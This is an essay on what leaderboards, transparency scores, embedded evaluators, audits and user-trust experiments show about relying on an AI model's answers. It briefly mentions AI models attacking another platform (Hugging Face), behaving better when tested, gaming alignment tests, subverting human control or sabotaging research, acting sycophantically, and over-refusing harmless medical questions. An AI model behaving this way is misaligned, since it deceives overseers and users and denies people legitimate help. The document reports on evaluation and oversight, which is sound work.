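On LMArena, originally called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models using millions of these votes. It began as a university project and now sells evaluation services to developers. A high rank is evidence that visitors like a model's answers. Visitors can vote without knowing whether an answer is true, so they can end up rewarding a pleasing mistake, as users can with thumbs-up ratings.

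Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking was also unfair. They found that LMArena had let some developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish a score for only one. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models that anyone can download had received about 30% combined. When they trained a model on this data, its win rate more than doubled on an automated test built from similar questions.

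LMArena replied that it publishes scores only for models that developers release, so developers can't advertise their best private result. It also disputed some of the paper's numbers and called one of the paper's simulations flawed for assuming that all of a developer's versions were equally good, which would make the top score a matter of luck.

Both sides have a point. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the top version's score will be about 20 points too high. If the versions differ in quality, the top one may deserve much of its lead. New votes on the released version can remove the effect of luck, but they can't show whether the developer tuned the model to voters' tastes at the expense of accuracy. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the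 ranking.

Llama 4 shows why the version matters. Meta submitted an experimental version of its Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, where it took second place. When LMArena later added the version that people could download, that version came 32nd. Someone who chose Maverick for its rank would have got a different model from the one voters had liked.

### Grades for disclosure and safety practice

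In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how people use their models. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 41, down from 58 in the previous edition. The researchers used public documents and information that companies chose to provide, and no company could block its score.

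These scores measure openness. A company can earn points by describing its tests fully even if its model did badly on them, so IBM's 95 doesn't show that its models are accurate. Openness still helps indirectly, because a company that publishes its error rates by subject gives outsiders something to check.

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to judge how companies manage risk. Anthropic's C+ was the best grade in summer 2026. Companies can't block their grades, but they supply some of the evidence. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its model o3. The Future of Life Institute could record that this testing had taken place, but it did not repeat the tests. A good grade is therefore evidence about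 a company's safety policies, based partly on the company's own account of them.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could do harm while only the company is using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

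For the user's question, however, the final version is the right one to test, because she is reading an answer from a model that OpenAI has released. What OpenAI's systems did during development still matters a great deal for public safety.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026),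 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says its role looks a lot like contract work. The other arrangements differ in what the evaluators can see and publish.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and the way it builds them | Six people, with tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories |
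| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model and records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
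| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only internally |

The right to redact has already affected how much evidence readers can check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this material could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted,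 the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much more in the October assessment than in the earlier report.

Evaluators can also miss things because developers limit their access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research also complained, saying OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

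Complaints like these let evaluators warn readers not to take a clean report too seriously when the company has withheld what they asked to see. Transluce has promised to list what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If evaluators had to keep quiet about such limits, readers couldn't tell whether a report that found nothing wrong was based on a thorough search or hardly any search at all.

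A more basic difficulty is that evaluators may have little to verify. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on published alignment tests may simply have learned to pass them. Answers about drug interactions are easier to evaluate, because testers can check them against a pharmacy reference work.

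### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that they face no penalty for missing the deadline.

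The auditors will check safety controls. A list of planned controls, also due by the end of the year, will cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due only in January. So the companies may hire their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check for. Until the auditors publish something, the agreement is evidence that six companies accept the idea of outside audits, but not of how any model performs.

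Professional auditors have criticised the accord. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by one of them, argues that auditors who do the work properly need rules to stop those who don't from undercutting them. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who runs a firm that sells audits of this kind, asks who will audit the auditors. She would gain from stricter requirements, but she and the other auditor may still be right, since people who sell audits know how a competitor could do one badly.

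### When the examined company pays

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is an example of a possible conflict of interest. Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

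Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, have a similar conflict of interest. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares two agencies that switched at different times. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in July 1974. Standard & Poor's raised its ratings only where it had most to gain, for example on bonds that were likely to bring in high fees.

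The conflict did more damage with complicated new products. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 securities built from pools of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. A leading agency had often given its top rating to a larger share of a security than its own main model supported. The securities with the largest adjustments to the model's result were later downgraded the most.

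Rating agencies have long replied that their reputation is worth more than any single fee. This is Klein and Leffler's argument again, and it works best when buyers eventually see the result and no single customer matters much. Ordinary company bonds fit both conditions, since buyers can see whether a bond defaults and an agency rates thousands of them. AI auditors are closer to the agencies that rated the complicated securities. They will have a few very large customers and a new product, and the failures they are looking for may be rare or hidden.

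Competition may not help either. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. This supports the auditor's worry about being undercut.

A developer can also shop around for a favorable audit. Suppose a careful auditor finds a serious fault at 10% of reliable developers and 50% of less reliable ones. A clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. But if each developer hires three auditors whose errors are independent and publishes only a clean report, 99.9% of reliable developers and 87.5% of less reliable ones will have one to publish. The ratio falls to 1.14, even though every auditor was honest. Meta's 27 private versions raise the same concern.

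Governments and researchers have tried several remedies:

- **A rating that someone else pays for.** Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating it too.
- **Assigning the agency.** In 2010, the US Senate backed a plan for a board to choose which agency rated each new complex security. The final law called for a study first, and the regulator did not adopt the plan.
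- **Assigning, paying and checking auditors centrally.** Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. In the experiment, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

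The Indian experiment is the most encouraging, though it changed several things at once and measured something with an agreed method. Testing an assistant on drug interactions would be similar. A central fund could pay for the test, someone other than the developer could choose the testers, and pharmacists could re-mark a sample of the answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

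An evaluator that the developer doesn't pay can still have conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot beyond the cost of computing, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides whether to grant it more access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't, arguing that such ties would disqualify a financial auditor and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. METR's openness about these ties counts in its favour. Stricter rules on independence could also leave companies with evaluators who have less expertise, because few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them and many of those people know one another.

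### What a safety result shows about everyday answers

Even an independent evaluator could tell users little if it didn't test the kind of task they need the model for. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic explained that the tests used difficult, high-stakes simulations "rather than ordinary use cases". That was sensible, because the tests were meant to find behaviour that seldom shows up in ordinary use, but a user with an ordinary question can learn little from them.

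Tests for deception come closest to her concern. If a model does badly on them, she has reason to doubt its answers, because a deceptive model might give her false information. But a model that does well can still make unintentional mistakes, which probably account for most wrong answers about medicines.

Passing a test for dangerous knowledge may even be a sign that a model is less useful for ordinary questions. A model can pass a biological weapons test because it knows too little biology to help anyone, in which case it may also know little about medicines. It can also pass because its safeguards make it refuse, and those safeguards might make it refuse harmless questions about medicines too.

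A good safety result could still be indirect evidence of accuracy, since a company that is careful about one thing may be careful about others. Suppose 90% of reliable developers and 80% of less reliable ones pass a safety audit. If the user started with even odds that the developer was reliable, as in the earlier example, a pass would raise the accuracy she should expect from 85.0% to only 85.6%. A failure would change her estimate more, lowering it to 81.7%, because failing is twice as common among the less reliable developers.

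An audit is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model if it checks whether the company tells the truth. METR, for example, compared Anthropic's public statements with what the company wrote privately. If several such comparisons found no important differences, that person would have good reason to believe the company's published error rates as well.

A model's accuracy in a specialist field is also weak evidence that it is safe. A model that is excellent on drug interactions may know enough chemistry to be dangerous, and it may be better than a weaker model at recognising when someone is testing it. Pharmacists who found it accurate would have learned nothing about whether it would sabotage its developer's research.

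In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues, who work at Google, want evaluation to cover what the user needs. They argue that an AI system people learn from should have to demonstrate its competence as a source of knowledge, and that others should be able to show when it is wrong. A certificate based on this proposal would state the model's version, the subject covered and the error rate. Tests such as AA-Omniscience already provide something similar for general knowledge, but none of the embedded evaluators or the accord's auditors has taken on this task.

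### A medical test in a scientific journal

Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, is much closer to everyday use. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes how the company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

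Microsoft built the system, designed the test and paid for it. Unlike a system card, though, the paper went through peer review. Specialists with no stake in the product read the methods before publication, and the editors of *Science* could have rejected the paper.

Such readers might object to the comparison in an earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which Microsoft released before peer review. The system solved about 80% of hard cases and physicians about 20%. But the physicians had to work without textbooks, colleagues or search engines, which doctors can use in practice, and all the cases were unusually difficult. The published study let physicians use references and added more typical cases. These changes make the comparison fairer, whether or not reviewers asked for them, and the physicians scored higher on hard cases than in the earlier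 version.

But reviewers usually judge a written account and seldom run the system themselves, so they rely on the company to report its results honestly. They also can't see studies that a company never submits. The cancer drug studies that Goldman cites were published too, and those funded by drug companies were still far less likely to reach unfavourable conclusions.

The study supports a fairly narrow claim, that MAI-DxO diagnosed these simulated cases better than these physicians did. The 2025 version of MAI-DxO was a system that directed another company's model to play a panel of doctors who proposed diagnoses, chose tests and challenged each other. Its best-known result used OpenAI's o3. Someone who asks Microsoft's Copilot a quick question can't assume that the same process produces the answer. Diagnosis is also a different task from judging whether two medicines are safe together.

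The study also didn't test how patients use the model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the conversation. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a user who forgets to mention her weak kidneys could still get a wrong answer from a system that did very well in the *Science* study.

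## Whether users respond to who made the model

A developer's good reputation justifies the user's belief about her painkiller only if she holds the belief because of that reputation, and not because the answer is fluent or she always believes the assistant. Philosophers call this the basing requirement.

A rough test of whether she meets this requirement is to ask what she would believe if the reputation were different. If she read that the company's models had done badly in tests on medicines and still believed the answer just as firmly, her belief probably never depended on the reputation.

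The test is rough because people can have more than one reason. Even after the reputation had gone, she might keep her belief because of the leaflet in the packet. Philosophers also disagree about whether a reason has to cause the belief it supports. Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who comes to believe from tarot cards that his client is innocent, and only then finds a sound proof of it in the evidence. Lehrer thought the lawyer knows his client is innocent, although his belief still comes from the cards. Many philosophers reject this verdict, but if Lehrer is right, a user who has always believed her assistant out of habit could become justified in believing it by learning its record.

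Researchers can't observe one person's reasons directly, but they can give many people the same answer under different developers' names and compare what they believe afterwards. They should expect a sensible response to the name to be small, because in the earlier example, learning that a developer was well regarded raised the accuracy a user should expect from 85.0% to only 88.3%.

### One model with two nationalities

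For *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds in April 2026. They introduced it to some people as DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and to others as ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Everyone actually debated OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told to argue against whatever the person believed. The topic was either whether national security requires some government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

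People rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the debate. On average they moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side, and the label made no detectable difference. The results were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. The researchers could also rule out a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). In the transcripts, people also conceded points equally often to both chatbots, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin.

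The label affected how people rated the model before the debate. Those who expected a Chinese model rated its benevolence and integrity 0.26 standard deviations lower, but rated its competence the same. Its arguments still persuaded them just as much.

That may be reasonable, because people can judge an argument about social media for themselves. Someone who distrusts a speaker may still notice that he has a good point. The experiment measured persuasion by argument, but the user with the bad back can't judge pharmacology for herself and takes the answer on trust, so a label might affect her more.

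The study also didn't test the effect of an earned reputation, because the companies were invented and had no record of accuracy. Participants could respond only to the companies' nationality. China had no obvious interest in misleading Americans on either topic, and GPT-4o was equally polite under both names. The study also excluded 40 people who couldn't recall the model's name or origin. The remaining participants had therefore noticed the label, but many ordinary users may never notice who made the model they are using.

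### Accusing a real product of bias

People's beliefs do respond to some information about a source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 American adults who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, under its own name, tried to talk each person out of one of them. Beforehand, the researchers assigned people at random to one of four groups:

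- The first group read nothing.
- The second read a general warning that AI systems can be biased.
- The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed.
- The fourth read the same claim along with true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other side.

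On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the first group, 0.93 in the third and 0.86 in the fourth. The claim of political bias therefore made ChatGPT 23% less persuasive on its own and 28% less persuasive when combined with the facts about Altman. The general warning had no detectable effect.

This experiment comes closer to varying a real developer's reputation than the nationality experiment did, but most of the effect came from the claim about the model. The facts about the company's chief executive added only 0.07 points, well within the margin of error. The experiment also concerned political loyalty and gave people no information about how often ChatGPT is right.

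Warning people that ChatGPT leaned against their party made it less persuasive, whether or not their misconception matched their party's position. People have some reason to discount what a source says about politics if it leans against their party. But a Democrat who thinks that tax cuts pay for themselves, and who hears that ChatGPT leans right, should be more impressed when it denies this, because the denial goes against its supposed bias. The warnings reduced persuasion even in such cases, so people were probably reacting partly to the source being from the other side. Those who read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued harder, and only 22% of them gave up their misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who read no warning.

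Liu and colleagues suggest that their label had no such effect because Americans feel less hostility towards a Chinese company than towards the rival party. Another possible explanation is that a claim of political bias gave people a specific reason to expect misleading arguments about economic policy, whereas an unknown company's nationality gave them no comparable reason to doubt what its chatbot said about social media.

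### When a warning lowers trust

A warning can also be directly about a model's accuracy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. A third read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read this plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

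The table gives the effects of the two stronger warnings, in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| What the researchers measured | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
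| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The first three effects were statistically significant and the last two were not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. This would be a bad sign for a user's justification, because the warning is a defeater, a reason to doubt the chatbot's support. Someone who accepts the warning and stays just as sure that she was right hasn't based her belief on the chatbot's reliability.

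The evidence for a gap between trust and influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they had been in the right by almost as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. The effect on this belief may be real but too small for the experiment to detect. Its range of uncertainty extends to about 0.2 standard deviations, beyond the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth detecting. All the effects in the table are small. People may also find it harder to discount praise of themselves than a claim about medicines.

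Reported trust can also change less than belief does. In the political experiment, the strongest warning lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations but raised their remaining agreement with the misconception by 0.22. So a researcher who wants to know whether people's beliefs depend on a source's reputation has to measure the beliefs themselves rather than just ask about trust.

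Users may be responding to the answer itself rather than to who made the model. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu and Jobanputra, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 participants that varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. Detailed answers with medium confidence were associated with the largest overall changes in belief, while very confident answers led fewer people to switch sides. A user who responds to detail and confidence would do so whichever company made the model.

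### Trust in companies and trust in their products

Many Americans use chatbots although they have little confidence in the companies behind them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. In the same survey of 5,119 people, large majorities lacked confidence that the companies would manage AI responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). Using a chatbot and distrusting its maker can be consistent, since someone can think that a company is reckless with personal data and still expect its chatbot to get a recipe right. But users who lack confidence in the company can't be relying on its chatbot because they think the company is responsible.

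*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey that asked 1,099 American adults about their trust in both AI companies and AI systems. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.42 for the companies, 3.75 for chatbots and 3.99 for large language models. People who trusted the AI industry more tended to trust AI technologies more, with a correlation of 0.67 out of a possible 1.

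Trust in AI technologies correlated almost as strongly with trust in governments (0.62), which don't make chatbots. Some people are probably just more trusting than others, so the correlation with trust in companies doesn't establish that a company's reputation carries over to its products. The survey questions were also about companies and chatbots in general, so the results can't show whether someone who trusts Google more than Meta also believes Google's model more.

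*Few People Trust AI*, which reports survey results from the reputation consultancy Caliber, found that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have fairly solid reputations, while Meta has the lowest score for trust and liking, 61 out of 100. Yet Caliber's *What Companies Need to Know About AI's Trust Problem* reports that only one person in five trusts what AI tools produce, though more than 40% use one several times a week. People may like Google for its search engine or maps without extending that opinion to its chatbot.

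Caliber also found that few people had heard of Anthropic, Mistral and other smaller AI companies. Someone who has never heard of a developer can't base a belief on its reputation.

Some people choose an assistant by its developer. In a poll on SciPinion, a platform that collects scientists' opinions, one respondent trusted Google most because of a long history with its services, "even though ChatGPT currently performs better". This respondent put the company's general reputation ahead of evidence about the models. Another relied on their own experience with the product, trusting Gemini because it had never, as far as they could remember, given them a false answer.

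Reputation could therefore affect which assistant people open without affecting how firmly they believe it. Suppose the user picked her assistant because of its developer's reputation but would have believed any assistant she was using. The reputation explains why she got this company's answer but not why she believes it, so her belief fails the basing requirement. Experiments that assign everyone a chatbot would miss this effect on choice.

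People may turn to AI because they distrust the people they could ask instead. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. Those who trusted peers, adults and priests less were more likely to choose AI. The sample was small and the finding is a correlation, but a student who chooses a chatbot because they distrust adults need not have any view of the company that made it.

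### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both domestic and foreign AI products. Respondents rated their trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT, an American one, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek scored slightly higher on cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50), and clearly higher on affective trust, which concerns emotional connection and support (3.44 against 3.18).

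The paper's main explanation is "institutional trust", by which it means trust in the government's handling of AI, not in the developers. The table compares people one standard deviation below and above average on that measure.

| Kind of trust | Trust in government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Cognitive | High | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Affective | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 |
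| Affective | High | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People who trusted the government more also trusted both assistants more, but the difference was larger for DeepSeek. This could be reasonable if they believed the government competently checks whether domestic models are accurate. But the survey didn't measure that belief, and DeepSeek's advantage was greater for emotional trust than for competence. The survey also can't establish that trust in government caused the difference, and many participants were students. The pattern may not hold in other countries, where trust in government can differ widely. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2026) reports that 81% of people in Singapore trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States.

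Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai for *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, and 17 of them strongly preferred Chinese tools. Few gave technical reasons. Some wanted their data to stay in China, and a teacher felt proud that the country had its own AI. These may be good reasons to use a product, but they aren't evidence that its answers are true.

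A few interviewees had reasons for treating companies' models differently. A lawyer had found that Chinese models gave stock replies about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms. He based how much he believed the models on this difference, which is evidence of how they handle one subject. A graduate student normally used DeepSeek to keep her data in China, but took complaints about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't learn of them. She also called this trust, although it concerned her safety and not the accuracy of the answers.

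### Labels on products and brands

A trustworthiness label can change people's opinion of a product without changing their opinion of the company that makes it. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people invented smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products had a traffic-light label, modelled on a European food label, that rated their trustworthiness from low to high. A better rating made people trust the product more, want to use it more and value it at a higher price, but it didn't affect their opinion of the brand.

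If people judged real developers this way, a company whose models did badly in tests could keep its good reputation, and a careful newcomer would struggle to earn one. But the brands in the experiment had no history, and participants may have sensibly waited for more evidence than one label. Participants also never used the products, so the experiment can't show whether the labels would change what people believe when a voice assistant answers a question.

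Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as products with a middling label. That is a fair guess if nobody has examined the product, but it is too generous if companies can choose whether to display their results, since companies with poor results will tend to leave the label off.

### Real names on identical answers

None of these experiments put the names of real developers on identical answers, but researchers have done so with AI models as the judges. The 2025 study *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias* had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compare texts that each had written. Gemini preferred its own texts 11% of the time with true labels, and 51% of the time when the researchers labelled them as Claude's.

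*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that using real names makes it hard to tell whether a judge is favouring itself or responding to a model's reputation. Self-preference can't easily explain why Gemini marked down texts that carried its own name, though, so something like reputation may have influenced those judgements.

Names mattered much less in a test on medical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places too favourably on average when they couldn't see who had written them. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. The judges probably responded mostly to style, as people may too. But results from AI judges don't show how people would respond to the names.

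The closest experiment with people tested labels for the type of author. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of identical news comments from 1 to 5. Each group saw the comments either without a label or labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both. Ratings of comments with sound reasoning hardly differed between groups. But comments with faulty reasoning scored about 3.4 when they were credited to a human, with or without AI help, and only 2.4 without a label. People in the two human-author groups also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they checked the reasoning less carefully.

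If a respected developer's name worked the same way, it would make little difference when the model was right and do most of its harm when the model was wrong. No published experiment appears to test this, although one may exist outside the computer-science literature.

A good experiment would use questions that participants can't answer themselves, such as whether two medicines are safe together. Researchers could put many of these questions to several companies' models and keep the ones that all the models answered the same way, including some they all got wrong. They could then show participants the shared answer under any of the companies' names without lying about where it came from.

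Participants would first rate how accurate they thought each developer's models were about medicines and, separately, how much they liked the company. They would then estimate the chance that two medicines are safe together, before and after reading a model's answer. Some would see the name of a developer they had rated highly, some the name of one they had rated poorly, and others no name. If someone rated one developer far above another but believed both equally, her beliefs probably wouldn't rest on reputation. If she rated them the same, comparing her responses to the two names wouldn't show whether reputation affected her beliefs.

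The researchers would also have to vary the developer's reputation. Some participants could read a real, independent test of how accurate the developer's models are about medicines, and others a report of the developer's growing revenue. If participants believe an answer because of the developer's reputation for accuracy, the test should affect their beliefs and the revenue report should not. Another group could choose between assistants before reading an answer, which would show whether reputation affects people's choice of assistant more than their beliefs.

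The experiment would have to be fairly large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 580 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3.3-point rise from the earlier example. Comparing a well-regarded developer with one that isn't would be more efficient than comparing a name with no name, since researchers would need only about 90 people per group to detect the 8.3-point difference. At the end, they would have to tell all participants the correct answers, since some might be taking the medicines.

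## How much weight the developer's name should carry

A user who thinks well of a developer usually has other evidence too. She may remember something her doctor told her, and she can read the leaflet that came with her medicine or ask a second assistant. She has to decide how much weight to give the developer's name alongside that evidence.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that a legitimate authority's orders replace the reasons people would otherwise act on. A driver who stops when a police officer raises a hand doesn't weigh the signal against her own view of the traffic. Raz thought expert advice works similarly, because people who keep going back to their own assessment of the evidence lose the benefit of asking an expert.

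Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief, in an argument that Sarah Wright's *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) describes as an extension of Raz's case for political authority. As Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) presents it, her Preemption Thesis holds that someone who realises that an authority believes a claim should adopt the belief and let the authority's view replace all their own earlier reasons on the matter.

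Track records provide the main argument for preemption. Suppose the assistant is right about 88.3% of yes-or-no questions about medicines, the figure from the earlier example of a well-regarded developer, and the user's hunches are right 60% of the time. If she follows her hunch whenever the two differ, she will be right 60% of the time. If she follows her hunch in half of those cases, she will be right 74% of the time. She does best by always going with the assistant, which makes her right 88.3% of the time.

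Jennifer Lackey and other defenders of the total evidence view hold that an authority's word is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. The same figures support this view. If the user's hunches and the assistant's answers go wrong independently, she should be 92% confident in the assistant's answer when her hunch agrees with it and 83% confident when it doesn't. If she follows preemption and ignores her hunch, she will still believe the answer more likely to be correct, but she will lose information about how confident to be. A preemptionist could reply that most people overrate their hunches and would do better to ignore them than to try to weigh them.

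That reply is weaker when someone's own reasons are good. Jäger criticises preemption partly for how it treats people who already agree with the authority. A pharmacist may know why two medicines are compatible. On Zagzebski's thesis, the pharmacist would have to replace her own reasons with the fact that an authority agrees. If she then learned that the authority was out of date, she would have no reason left for a belief she once held on excellent grounds.

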